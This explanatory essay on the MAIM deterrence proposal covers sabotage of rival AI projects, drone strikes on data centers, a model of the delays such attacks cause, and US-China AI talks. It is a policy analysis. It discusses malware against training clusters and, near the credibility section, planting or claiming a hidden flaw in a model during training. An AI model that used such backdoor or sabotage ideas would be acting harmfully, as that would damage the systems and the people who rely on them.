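Hendrycks and Khoja want to use the time that MAIM gains to reach verified agreements. They think that no wary government would accept a voluntary halt unless it could detect and stop cheating, and that the threat of sabotage gives even reluctant governments a reason to allow inspections. In Iran, by contrast, inspectors lost access to the enrichment plants after an actual attack, but Hendrycks and Khoja hope that the threat alone will usually be enough.

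Robert Wright, an American journalist, interviewed Hendrycks on the day the paper came out. In his introduction to the interview, *Mutually Assured AI Malfunction*, Wright objects that MAIM's rules are fuzzier than MAD's and that each side could easily misread the other. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* raises a related doubt about how much rivals can see.

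The nuclear analogy can also support the opposite policy. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) describes a 2022 proposal by Baum and colleagues as drawing on deterrence logic similar to MAIM's. They suggested that states threaten to retaliate for attacks on essential AI infrastructure, which could let rival AI powers coexist fairly peacefully. Their threat would protect data centers, whereas MAIM requires them to stay vulnerable. If one country adopted Baum's policy and its rival adopted MAIM, each would see its own threat as defensive, and the first act of sabotage would oblige the victim to respond.

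### How does MAIM differ from enforcing a treaty?

Readers on LessWrong noticed that MAIM's escalation ladder leads to the same airstrikes that Yudkowsky had called for two years earlier. The main difference is the order, since Yudkowsky and MIRI want the great powers to agree on a ban first and then enforce it together. Hendrycks and his coauthors expect the great powers to threaten each other first, and hope the threats lead to an agreement. Hendrycks's group considers a moratorium without such threats unstable, because either side could abandon it at any time.

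MAIM can begin with the spies and cyber weapons a state already has. Hendrycks and Khoja say that its minimal forms need no new treaty, although the more stable forms include verification and enforcement. By contrast, MIRI's draft agreement depends on Washington and Beijing agreeing at the outset to stop their own most advanced AI work, which neither has offered to do.

MAIM would mainly restrain the United States and China, whereas an enforcement coalition led by those two countries would mostly threaten smaller ones. MAIM would also apply to a secret national project modeled on the Manhattan Project. Some American writers proposed such a project before the paper appeared, but Hendrycks expects rivals would notice it. He says a trillion-dollar data center in the desert would be visible to satellites, and people would notice if several hundred top researchers disappeared.

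In his newsletter, Anthropic cofounder Jack Clark describes another option, in which the United States would halt its own frontier work above set limits and prevent or destroy foreign programs. Like MAIM, this would need no treaty, but the United States would be the only enforcer. It would also require more US restraint than MAIM, under which the country could keep developing AI as long as it stayed short of the redline.

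MAIM has a weaker legal basis than MIRI's agreement because it does not rely on a treaty whose members consent beforehand to being attacked. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND call the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive." Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the description better fits a bid for total dominance, which they think states could treat as an act of war. They also expect international norms to change as governments understand the danger. Until those norms change, a state that bombed a rival's data center to enforce MAIM would violate the UN Charter.

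## Could bombs or malware stop an AI project?

In 2026 Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centers in the Gulf, and Ukrainian drones hit three belonging to the Russian internet company Yandex. The attacks were part of wars already under way, and neither attacker was trying to stop a frontier AI project. They are good evidence that drones can disable a data center, but they don't help much in estimating how quickly a determined government could restart an AI project.

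The most detailed estimate of how long an attack would delay AI comes from a model posted on the forum LessWrong in 2026. In the model, even very large attacks on American or Chinese chips delay superintelligence by only a few years. A small country that could not buy new chips would probably find it much harder to recover.

### Amazon's losses in the Gulf

The Iranian drones struck in early March, soon after the war with the United States and Israel began. They damaged two data centers in the United Arab Emirates and one in Bahrain. The strikes harmed the buildings and cut off electricity, and the water used to fight the fires ruined more equipment.

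Amazon, like other cloud companies, divides each region into availability zones, groups of data centers separate enough that a fire or power failure should affect only one of them. The drones damaged several zones at once. *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reports that in September Amazon gave up on recovering data that customers had stored only in one of its three UAE zones. Amazon had also lost data stored only in Bahrain, and after six months it was still working on the other two UAE zones, according to Meduza's *Ukrainian drone strikes have plunged Russia’s internet into crisis*. Most customers were running again by then because they had restored backups or copied their data to other regions.

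The damage hardly affected Amazon's growth. The company had committed $220 billion to capital spending in 2026, mostly for new infrastructure. A few weeks before the September announcement, it unveiled plans for another $6 billion campus in Louisiana.

### Ukraine's strikes on Yandex

Russia had been attacking Ukrainian data centers and called the attacks a "mandatory digital detox." Ukraine retaliated by striking three of Yandex's six large data centers on 8, 9 and 11 October, and two of the three shut down completely.

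Yandex had prepared for the loss of one site. It regularly practiced switching off a data center and moving the work to the others, and it did this after the first strike, although its network connectivity fell to about 70 percent of normal that day (Antoniuk, 2026, *Major Yandex data center in Russia hit by Ukrainian drone strike*). By the third strike it had no spare capacity. Russians could not order taxis, make payments or read their email, and banks and shops that rented Yandex's servers went down too.

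Most of the recovery took weeks, though Meduza had expected a full recovery to take months. The Russian newspaper Vedomosti reported that Yandex said on 29 October it had restored the key functions of all its services. By 10 November it had recovered 97.16 percent of its cloud customers' data. It could not recover the rest because the equipment was too badly damaged and those customers had no backups on the platform, according to Meduza's *Yandex admits it cannot restore nearly 3% of customer data* (2026). Yandex withdrew its financial forecasts for the year but said it would not change its development plans, according to Meduza's *Yandex withdraws annual revenue forecast after Ukrainian strikes on data centers* (2026).

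The strikes may have done more lasting harm to Yandex's AI research. Its three supercomputers are in the data centers that Ukraine hit, and they run on American-designed Nvidia A100 chips that Russia cannot easily replace, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*. Training a large model requires specialized chips, whereas email can run on almost any server. The article predicts that the strikes will set Russian AI back further but make almost no difference to the global race, because Russia is already as much as three to five years behind the United States and China.

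### New plans for Stargate UAE

Iran has also threatened Stargate UAE, a $30 billion data center that OpenAI and its partners are building in the Emirates. In April, Iran's Revolutionary Guards released a video showing the site and promised to attack such targets if the United States bombed Iranian power plants, according to NYU Stern's *Big Tech's Data Center Assumptions Are Unraveling* (2026).

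Stargate UAE is the first gigawatt of a five-gigawatt campus originally planned for a single 26-square-kilometer site. Six people familiar with the plan told Reuters that the Emirati government was revising it by September. Most of the later data centers will now probably be built elsewhere in the country. Officials were considering building some of them underground and putting the most sensitive ones inside mountains. They also expected to add air defenses, blast-resistant concrete, and backup power and cooling. The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026) adds that G42, which leads the project, said work was progressing as planned. It is unclear how much the changes will cost or how long they will take.

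Iraq also spread out and protected its nuclear sites after Israel bombed Osirak. The Emirati government began its review soon after the first Iranian attacks, although those attacks had not hit Stargate. A government that bombs one data center should therefore expect both the victim and other owners to make their data centers harder to destroy.

### A model of strikes on American and Chinese chips

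The LessWrong model starts with a forecast of the world's compute and divides it between countries using data on known clusters. China starts with about 14 percent of the total. Its share falls to 9 percent by the time of the attack because the model assumes that the United States will have closed some of the channels through which China gets American chips.

The model then sets a target, such as the compute a developer would need to train a superintelligence. It measures this in effective compute, which counts better software as if it were extra hardware. If researchers learn to train an equally good AI model with half as many operations, their effective compute doubles without any new chips. Researchers make such discoveries partly by running experiments on chips, so an attack that destroys chips also slows software progress. The delay is how much later the country reaches the target because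 of the attack.

The smallest attacks in the model hit either the largest data centers or the chip factories. Destroying 50 to 90 percent of a country's chips barely delays superintelligence, because each year brings more new compute than the last. At their most effective, attacks on the factories cause a delay nearly ten times as long. But they work best early, while AI is still immature, because by the time anyone has clear evidence of dangerous AI models, the developer already has most of the chips it needs.

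A medium attack hits both the data centers and the factories. Its maximum delay is not much longer than that of attacking the factories alone, but it stays effective until later. In the largest attack, the attacker also destroys 90 percent of new compute every month. This causes much longer delays because the factories produce few chips and most of those are soon destroyed. Each further loss also does more harm than the last, since a developer with plenty of chips can give up its least useful experiments first.

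A simpler calculation, which uses invented numbers and assumes no software progress, shows why timing matters so much. Suppose a country's stock of chips doubles every year. An attack on its data centers destroys 90 percent of the stock, and an attack on chip factories permanently cuts the supply of new chips by 90 percent.

| Chips the project needs | Delay if the attacker hits only data centers | Delay if the attacker hits only factories | Delay if the attacker hits both |
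|---|---|---|---|
| As many as the country has today | 11 months | None | 3.3 years |
| Twice as many | 6 months | 2.5 years | 3.3 years |
| Eight times as many | 2 months | 3.1 years | 3.3 years |

If the project needs eight times today's stock, most of those chips would have arrived after the attack anyway, so losing the existing ones delays it by only two months. If it needs no more than today's stock, an attack on the factories alone doesn't delay it. If the attacker hits both the existing chips and the factories, the country always has a tenth of the chips it would otherwise have had. That delays the project by 3.3 years, the time the stock takes to grow tenfold at this rate. If the attacker also destroyed nine out of ten new chips as they were installed, a project that needed twice today's stock would be delayed by 6.6 years.

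### What the survivor can do with the remaining chips

The calculation so far treats all of a country's chips as one project, but several companies own them and use many of them to serve customers. After an attack, a government could take over the surviving chips and give them to its leading lab. In the LessWrong model, the lab gets 90% of them and uses them all for research, which nearly cancels the delay from a medium attack.

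Suppose the leading lab has 15 percent of its country's chips. Under the model's assumptions, serving customers initially takes up 37 percent of a leading lab's compute, which leaves this lab about 9 percent of the country's chips for research. If an attack destroys 90 percent of the country's chips and the government gives the lab nine tenths of what is left, the lab again has 9 percent of the original number. Other companies and their customers lose nearly everything, but research continues on about as many chips as before.

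A weak attack on the chip supply alone could even leave the lab with more chips for research than it would otherwise have had. In an example from the model's author, a Chinese blockade of Taiwan frightens the US government into concentrating American compute in one project.

Seizing cloud computing chips would seriously disrupt hospitals, banks and the armed forces, which also use them. A government would need the legal power to do it, and engineers would need time to make scattered clusters work together. In the model, the takeover happens in the same month as the attack, which is optimistic. But even a takeover that took a year would shorten a delay of two or three years.

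### Is the delay one to five years, or at most three?

The model's author sums up the results as a delay of roughly one to five years. That range covers attacks at any time. The author also reports that no attack in the final year before superintelligence delayed it by more than three years, so any longer delay must come from an earlier attack, most likely one that included the factories.

The lower end of the range is also somewhat misleading. One year is a reasonable minimum for attacks that include the factories, but in the model a single attack on data centers causes a much shorter delay, and a government takeover of the remaining chips shortens it further. An attacker that waited for good evidence of an approaching superintelligence should therefore expect to gain between almost nothing and three years.

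Kreps and Fuhrmann found a similar trade-off for nuclear programs, where early strikes gain the most time but are the hardest to justify. Someone attacking an AI project early would have even less evidence to act on, because experts disagree about whether current methods lead to superintelligence and how soon.

A delay of up to three years may still justify an attack, depending on the attacker's losses. In the earlier bargaining example, an attack that harmed the declining state as much as a full war had to gain it about six years to be worthwhile. By that standard, a late attack on compute could be worthwhile only if the response stayed far short of war.

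The model's author also doubts that the attacker could make good use of the time an attack gained. The victim would probably move its research into protected sites under military control and work harder on AI that could defeat its attacker. If the attacker wanted to give researchers more time to make AI safe, the attack might gain that time but lead the victim to spend less of it on safety.

### How far to trust the model

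A much rougher estimate gives a similar answer. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* equates a tenfold advantage in compute with a lead of one to two years. An attack that destroyed 90 percent of a developer's chips, and kept it from replacing them, would therefore set it back by about one to two years. This estimate is lower than the 3.3 years in the table because it implies that effective compute grows by a factor of 3 to 10 every year, whereas the table is based on chips only doubling.

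The model assumes that the defender keeps to its original building schedule at any cost. Its author concedes that private investors and insurers might not want to pay for data centers that could be bombed, leaving governments to decide whether to pay. The events of 2026 don't settle this. Amazon kept spending, but only a small part of its business was at risk. The Emirati government also kept building, though it had to change its design. If an attack frightened investors in the United States and Congress hesitated to replace their money, the delay could be much longer than the model predicts. Every delay in the table would be twice as long if the stock of chips doubled every two years instead of every year.

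The model also favors the attacker by taking the share of chips destroyed as given, without accounting for how hard it would be to destroy them. Its author expects that a delay of several years would require hitting at least several dozen targets, many of them inside a country with nuclear weapons. Ukraine hit three Yandex sites in four days, but it borders Russia, and a long war had already stretched Russia's air defenses. China could hardly attack the United States in this way, because it would have far more sites to hit and its forces are much less able to strike across an ocean. China also relies on imported Nvidia chips, so wrecking the factories that supply the United States would damage its own AI industry.

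The length of the delay also depends on the least certain part of the model, its forecast of software progress. The forecast assumes that AI systems will do more and more AI research and that progress will speed up sharply as they do. A developer near the end of its project would then need fewer chips each month, so a late attack would gain little time. If progress is steadier, chips will matter more and an attack will cause a longer delay.

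The model covers only attacks on compute and its supply, not on electricity or researchers. Attacks on Iran's nuclear program targeted scientists as well as buildings. A similarly broad attack on an AI project might delay it longer, but it would kill more people and look more like a general war.

The broad results are more reliable than the numbers. As long as a country's stock of chips keeps growing quickly, an attack on existing data centers alone cannot delay a project for long. The table shows this without relying on a software forecast. The three-year limit does depend on the forecast, so it is less reliable.

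### How AI projects differ from nuclear sites as targets

In some ways, a data center is an easier target than a protected enrichment plant. The United States needed its heaviest conventional bombs to reach the halls at Fordow, whereas drones were enough to disable Amazon and Yandex sites. Most large data centers are above ground and designed to survive accidents, not attacks. After the third strike, Yandex changed its user agreement to disclaim liability for drone and missile damage.

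Developers could protect new data centers better by building them underground. Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that large AI data centers could easily go underground, but companies in the United States, China and Europe have already put some data centers in old mines, bunkers and caves, though most of these are far smaller than a gigawatt. The Emirati plans will be a useful test of how much larger an underground site can be. But burying a site would not hide it, because nearly all the electricity chips use turns into heat, which the owner has to release somewhere.

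Iran could spread its centrifuges among several plants without much loss, since each chain of centrifuges works independently. Training a large model is harder to divide because the chips constantly exchange results. Developers can split a training run among several data centers, but this requires fast connections and usually reduces efficiency. Scattering the chips for safety would therefore raise the cost of training even if nobody attacked, but the developer would lose much less in a bombing than if all its chips were in one place.

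The weights are the hardest part to destroy. Yandex recovered 97 percent of its cloud customers' data even though two of its six sites had shut down and some customers had made no backups. A single model's weights are tiny by comparison, and a developer that feared an attack could keep copies in several countries. Developers also save copies of a model during training, so an attack then would destroy the chips but only the work done since the last copy.

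These copies matter most if the model can already do AI research. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) discusses breakout time, the time a country would need to build a forbidden system once it stopped obeying limits. It warns that a country with an AI that could automate research might break out very quickly, even with limited compute. Iran's 60 percent uranium presents a similar danger, because Iran has already done nearly all the work of enriching it. The paper suggests that for a limit on AI to last, countries might have to delete their most capable models and go back to weaker ones. Inspectors can weigh uranium, but other countries would find it difficult to check that a country had really deleted its models.

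The knowledge would also survive. AI researchers publish many of their methods, and most of the people who know the unpublished ones would probably live through an attack on chips. Iraq had far fewer experts in 1981, but they were enough to start a much larger program.

An AI project's supply of equipment is more vulnerable than a nuclear program's. Iran built its own centrifuges, but no country makes the most advanced AI chips without foreign help. This matters less for the United States, which has friendly relations with the main suppliers and already owns most of the world's AI chips, but it could be decisive for a small holdout. Under MIRI's draft agreement, members would refuse to sell chips to such a country. The embargo would have the same effect as the attack on factories in the table, without anyone bombing a factory. If members then destroyed the country's only large data center,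 its position would match the last column, or be worse if it could not get any new chips.

In Yudkowsky's example, North Korea builds a data center with stolen chips, which it would have trouble replacing. Russia would also struggle to replace Yandex's chips, though less so. An attack on such a project could work as well as Israel's raid on the al-Kibar reactor, which Syria could not rebuild without North Korean help. It would work less well if the country had already trained or stolen a capable model, or if it could secretly rent compute abroad.

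### Could malware do better?

In a passage quoted in MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, Hendrycks says that even the most dangerous kind of project, an intelligence recursion, would probably take months and would be "discernible and disruptable through sabotage." If so, a short delay could be valuable. Stuxnet probably delayed Iran's enrichment by no more than a few months, which was little for a program already decades old, but a few months might be most of the time a recursion takes.

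However, Stuxnet's makers spent years studying Natanz before they did much damage. An attacker that began preparing only when it discovered a recursion would probably be too late. It would need to get into its rival's networks beforehand and keep that access while the rival replaced its equipment and software, which AI companies do far more often than centrifuge plant operators do.

The attacker would also have to choose between visible damage and quiet interference. If it disabled a data center or erased files, the developer would know at once and could restore its saved copies, as most of Amazon's and Yandex's customers did. Quiet interference with training might go unnoticed for longer, because training runs often go wrong without sabotage. AI developers would not have to rely on instrument readings, which Stuxnet faked at Natanz, because they can test whether the model itself has improved.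 But they wouldn't know how good the model would have been without sabotage, whereas an engineer at Natanz could compare each centrifuge's output with what its designers had promised.

Once a developer discovers an attack, it can fix the weakness and search for others. According to the LessWrong model, a few serious incidents would lead companies, with government help, to disconnect their most important clusters from outside networks, limit what each researcher knows, and screen employees more carefully. These precautions would make further sabotage harder, but they would also slow the developer's research, since people who can't share files or talk freely about their work make more mistakes and repeat each other's experiments. An attacker could therefore gain some delay from the precautions even after its malware had stopped working.

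AI is changing how hard these attacks are. Systems that find software flaws help an attacker get into a network, but they also let the owner find and repair the same flaws first. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, thinks China could very likely steal an American model if it wanted to, and that advances in attack or defense could change this. A theft would make sabotage less useful, because destroying the original project would not remove the stolen copy.

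In the short run, new tools for finding flaws probably help attackers more than they help a system's owner. An attacker needs only one unrepaired flaw, while the owner has to repair all the serious ones and may need weeks to install each repair without disrupting its own work. Over a longer period, the owner has some advantages because it can examine its own code and settings directly and replace old programs that are hard to secure.

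A leading AI developer can also use its newest model to protect itself before anyone else has one as good. A rival that is falling behind would attack with weaker AI, and the gap would be widest during a recursion, when the rival would most want the attack to succeed. Sabotage might therefore work better some months before a recursion than during one, though the attacker would then have less evidence that one was coming.

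Better software would protect less against a bribed employee or a faulty part installed by a supplier. Stuxnet got into Natanz without an internet connection. An AI company that disconnected its training clusters would still have to admit many engineers, contractors and equipment deliveries to install and maintain hundreds of thousands of chips.

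## Would the threat of sabotage hold rivals back?

Even a large attack on AI chips would probably delay superintelligence by no more than a few years. MAIM therefore depends on fear of sabotage making governments give up their attempts to build it. Researchers at MIRI, RAND and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank, doubt that the fear would be strong enough. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Oscar Delaney of IAPS estimates a chance of about 25 percent that Chinese threats or attacks will slow American AI by at least six months.

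David Abecassis of MIRI used the general theory of deterrence to list the conditions for a threat to work. The line between allowed and forbidden acts must be clear, rivals must be able to monitor it, and nobody must be able to get around it. The threatening state needs both the means and the will to act. The threatened state must expect to lose more than it could gain, and its leaders must respond to such calculations.

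### What would a government lose by stopping?

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) conclude in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* that even a believable threat of sabotage might not deter a government, because it would lose about as much by obeying the threat as by defying it. The government would have no AI program whether it halted the project itself or a rival destroyed it.

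Suppose, with invented numbers, that building a superintelligence first is worth 100 to a government and having no program is worth 0. If sabotage would leave it with 0 as well, it should keep going however likely sabotage is, since it has nothing more to lose. Stopping pays only if sabotage would leave the government worse off than stopping, and only if the chance of sabotage is greater than

(success − stopping) ÷ (success − sabotage),

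where each word stands for the value of that outcome.

| Assumption | Stopping | Sabotage | Success | Chance of sabotage at which stopping pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping and sabotage cost the same | 0 | 0 | 100 | Never |
| Sabotage also wastes an investment of 10 | 0 | −10 | 100 | Above 91% |
| Same, but the rival stops too, which is worth 30 | 30 | −10 | 100 | Above 64% |
| Same, but the winner has a one-in-five chance of losing control, worth −100 | 30 | −10 | 60 | Above 43% |
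| The rival stops too, but would add a punishment worth −100 to the sabotage | 30 | −110 | 100 | Above 33% |

In the last column, "sabotage" means sabotage that defeats the project. For that, the rival has to notice the project, decide to attack it, and succeed. If each step is 80 percent likely once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of all three is only 51 percent, which is enough in the last two rows but not in the others.

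The third row is the best case for MAIM as Hendrycks and Khoja describe it, because they want the threats to lead to an agreement that restrains both sides. A RAND study finds that the race to AGI could be a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country speeds up although both would be better off if neither did. The threat of sabotage makes speeding up less attractive. But a government gets the 30 only if its rival actually stops, and it won't count on that unless it can check.

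The fourth row shows why beliefs about the technology matter, since leaders who think they might lose control of a superintelligence are much easier to deter. The fifth row is deterrence by punishment, which Abecassis expects MAIM to fall back on because sabotage alone is too weak. Threatening punishment would also make a wider war more likely.

All five rows assume that sabotage ends the project. If a sabotaged project still had a 40 percent chance of finishing first, the government would get 40 minus the wasted 10, or 30. Stopping in the third row also yields 30, so even certain sabotage would not deter the government. Abecassis reports that in tabletop exercises, the American and Chinese sides have often sabotaged each other in secret and carried on more slowly. He has not yet seen a game in which sabotage halted AI development, though he says his sample is small.

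Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even against a rival that refuses to stop, since the rival might choose safer methods if others threatened to sabotage only the most dangerous ones. They also doubt that a government would press on at all costs if it expected a strong response. Abecassis concedes that leaders often avoid large gambles even when the odds are in their favor, so they might stop at a lower chance of sabotage than the table requires.

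In the United States, however, companies make most of the decisions about AI. A company may worry more about an American competitor overtaking it than about what China might do. For the threat to work, Washington would have to restrain its companies, and Abecassis thinks it might hesitate for fear of spoiling its own chance of winning.

### Can a government see what its rival is doing?

The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers that governments can track a rival's chips and data centers but may miss better algorithms, new model designs and more efficient use of data. DeepSeek-R1, for example, cost much less to develop than leading American models, and senior officials in both the Biden and Trump administrations said it surprised them. American intelligence agencies had apparently given little warning of such a large gain in efficiency.

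A government could also mistake a rival's ordinary project for a race to superintelligence, as the United States does in one of Arnold's examples when China stockpiles chips for a nationwide cloud service. The risk of such mistakes weakens deterrence even before anyone attacks, because a government gains less by stopping if its rival may sabotage it anyway. In the third row of the table, a one-in-four chance of a mistaken attack would lower the value of stopping from 30 to 20. Stopping would then be the better choice only if the chance of being sabotaged for pressing on were above 73 percent, up from 64 percent.

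Arnold thinks China could sabotage American AI projects more easily than the United States could sabotage Chinese ones. American labs are poorly guarded, while Chinese labs are harder to infiltrate, although leading Chinese companies increasingly publish their models. If he is right, MAIM would restrain the United States more than China.

Hendrycks and Khoja usually reply that any race for superintelligence would have this problem. That is a good defense against the charge that MAIM creates the danger, but it does not show that MAIM would deter anyone, because a government that expects to keep its project hidden has little reason to give it up.

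Hendrycks and Khoja also expect the threat of sabotage to persuade rivals to accept inspections. Abecassis calls this circular, because a government needs inspections to detect violations and can't credibly threaten to punish violations it can't detect. It could threaten something else until its rival admitted inspectors, but he knows of no precedent for that. Governments can already see some of a rival's work without inspections, since satellites can find large data centers and spies can read some companies' files. A government could begin with demands about what it can see, but these would mostly concern chips and buildings rather than the automated research that Hendrycks and Khoja most want to prevent.

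### Where would the line be?

Abecassis, Wildeford and Delaney all object that a developer could approach an intelligence recursion, MAIM's main redline, in steps that are each too small to justify an attack. This tactic is known as salami slicing.

Drawing the line earlier would give rivals more time, but it is hard to do without restricting ordinary products. A company that trains a model to write better software also gets a model that is better at AI research. Developers can't reliably predict how capable a model will be, and a foreign government would know even less. Developers can also improve a model after testing it, by giving it better tools or more training.

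The reply is that a vague line can still deter. Delaney gives the example of Russian aircraft entering NATO airspace. Nobody has said exactly what a Russian jet would have to do before NATO shot it down, yet Russia is probably more careful than it would be if it knew nothing would happen. But the example covers only uncertainty about the response, since radar can show both sides that a jet has crossed a border. Under MAIM, the two governments might not even agree that a recursion had started. Each small step that brought no response would also encourage the developer to take another.

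A recursion as fast as Abecassis fears could be over before China noticed it. Delaney adds that if progress is too slow, the United States may never get far enough ahead to alarm China. MAIM works best at a speed in between, and Delaney thinks a recursion that takes months to years, as Hendrycks and Khoja expect, would probably be about right.

### Would anyone notice a recursion beginning?

Anthropic estimated that its model Claude led 26 percent of its AI research and development in August 2026 (Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*), up from under 1 percent in February. People still supervised the work, so it was not the "fully autonomous" research that Hendrycks and Khoja define as a recursion. But their definition doesn't settle how to treat a company at 60 or 95 percent, with a few people reading summaries of what the AI has done.

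Other measures give a different impression of how close the redline is. In another Anthropic test, Claude chose the next step at difficult points in real research projects. It matched the human researchers' judgment 51 percent of the time in November 2025 and 64 percent in April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. In August Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster but probably not yet twice as fast, as Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports. A Chinese analyst tracking the share of work that Claude led would be much more alarmed than one tracking the speed of research.

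Even the 26 percent figure gives no clear date. If the share kept rising by about 25 percentage points every six months, it would reach 90 percent around December 2027. If it followed the S-shaped curve that often describes the spread of a new technology, it would get there around February 2027. Two data points are too few to tell which is right, and the share might stall well below 90 percent if the remaining work is much harder. The figures fit Hendrycks and Khoja's view that a rival would have months to react, but they also fit the critics' view that no single month would stand out as the time to react.

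For now, a rival hardly needs spies to follow this estimate. Anthropic published it on 17 September, and Chinese readers could find it the next morning in *Anthropic披露AI发展指标* (2026), a report by the Chinese news outlet 界面. But the rival would have to trust Anthropic, because the estimate relies on ratings by the company's own models. It would also depend on Anthropic continuing to publish. Anthropic has a reason to be open because, according to The Decoder, it wants the world to have a verifiable way to slow or pause AI development. But a company that expected foreign governments to sabotage it once the estimate got too high would have a strong reason to stop reporting it.

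Without such reports, the change would be hard to detect from outside. A data center looks much the same in satellite images whether people or AI systems are planning the experiments inside. A spy with access to the company's internal records could tell the difference, so rivals could detect that the redline had been crossed mainly while the company's security remained poor.

### Would the rival believe the threat?

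Mazarr and his RAND colleagues say that neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. They also doubt that intelligence about a rival's progress would ever be reliable enough to justify starting a war. In his later essay, Mazarr adds that a country that reached superintelligence before being attacked could prevent the attack, so the threat might no longer deter it when deterrence mattered most.

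Wildeford and Delaney point out that a rival could also deter the sabotage. American policy in 2018 left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China's leaders might rather risk American domination than a nuclear war. Hendrycks and Khoja cite the same kind of American threat as evidence that vague redlines work, but it may weaken their argument. If fear of nuclear retaliation protects the US power grid from China, it may also protect the data centers that depend on the grid.

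MAIM's escalation ladder only partly solves this problem. Its early steps are believable, but they are the least likely to stop a project. The later steps could do more damage, but a rival has more reason to think the threat to take them is a bluff. Delaney notes that China has issued many "final warnings" over the years without acting on them.

He also suggests a form of sabotage that takes few resources and avoids some of this trade-off. China could plant a hidden flaw in an American model during training, or merely claim that it had. The United States might then be afraid to use the model in its armed forces, and would lose much of the advantage it had hoped for. American engineers could search for the flaw or retrain the model, but a search that found nothing would not prove the model had no hidden flaw.

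Theft could also make the threat less believable. If China could copy each new American model soon after it was finished, it would never fall far behind and would have little reason to attack. A reader who defended MAIM in the comments on Wildeford and Delaney's essay argued that theft counts as a kind of sabotage, since it narrows the gap between the two countries. Theft would still leave the danger of losing control of a model, and might increase that danger by giving more people access to the model.

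Attacks on AI projects would also break with current norms. Governments treat training a model as ordinary business and a missile strike on a data center as an outrage. Hendrycks and Khoja expect these norms to change, and point out that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. The norms may change, but they would have to do so before the recursion begins for the threat to prevent it.

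### How seriously do Washington and Beijing take superintelligence?

Mazarr found in 2026 that neither the American nor the Chinese government seemed to expect a sudden and decisive shift in power. American officials assumed they were ahead and could stay ahead. Most reports suggested that Chinese experts saw a gradual contest, in which putting AI to use mattered as much as having the best model. Delaney adds that more influential figures in China than in America doubt that current methods will lead to superintelligence.

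The Chinese and US governments did talk about AI in 2026. On 21 September, four days after Anthropic published its estimate, Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described "candid" exchanges on AI during trade consultations. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (Wu, 2026) reported that, at a summit in Washington later that week, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and to hold a dialogue in November.

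The White House called these the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and a channel for "SI incidents." President Trump uses "super intelligence" for all AI, so the names may not reflect concern about superintelligence in particular. The Chinese version, which ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes beside the American one, uses only "AI."

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the US and China would share testing methods and that either could warn the other directly about a serious incident (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). A week later, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after a warning, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

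The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi Jinping called for the two countries to address AI's security risks and keep the technology under human control, while Trump opposed global rules (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026)). Bessent said afterwards that the two leaders had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)).

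These talks show that both governments worry about accidents and military uses of AI. Their announcements included no limit on automated research and no warning of sabotage. Either government might be preparing sabotage in secret, as Hendrycks and Khoja expect of any competent intelligence service, but a secret plan can't deter a rival that doesn't know about it. The incident channel could still become useful to MAIM by giving a worried government a quick way to ask what its rival was doing or to tell it to stop.

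### Delaney's estimate and the alternatives

Delaney breaks the argument for MAIM into three claims. He gives a 70 percent chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone builds a superintelligence. If so, he thinks it is 60 percent likely that China will act strongly enough to delay American AI by at least six months. If that happens, he gives a 60 percent chance that the United States will back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying these gives about a 25 percent chance that all three claims hold.

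The same numbers imply a 42 percent chance that China carries out serious sabotage, and a 17 percent chance that it does and the United States refuses to back down. Delaney's figures are personal judgments, and the events of 2026 give little support to the first two so far. But the estimates show that MAIM could fail either because nobody attacks or because an attack doesn't make the other side stop. The second failure would be far more dangerous.

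The critics disagree about what to do instead. Abecassis wants to keep the threats but move the line much earlier, to the making of advanced chips or their concentration in data centers. Rivals could monitor that far more easily, but it would mean giving up some useful AI. Mazarr would drop the threats. He proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and that the United States disperse and protect its own so that an attack would achieve little. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also want to make American AI resilient enough to withstand an attack.

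If the United States followed their advice, sabotage and the threat of it would both be less likely to work. China would then have to rely on American promises or on its own ability to keep up. Mazarr thinks China could accept this because superintelligence will arrive gradually and unevenly, with no moment when one country can dominate the other. Hendrycks and Khoja think a recursion could produce such a moment. If it did, a well-protected American project would leave China with only the most violent options.

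The United States already limits China's access to advanced chips, which slows a rival's AI without having to detect a recursion or fire a missile. It imposed further limits in November 2026, and analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) said these would test the two countries' improved relations.

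## Would an attack on an AI project lead to war between nuclear powers?

If an attack on an AI project did not make its owner back down, the outcome would depend heavily on the kind of attack. Covert sabotage would probably not start a war by itself, but bombing a data center inside the United States or China might.

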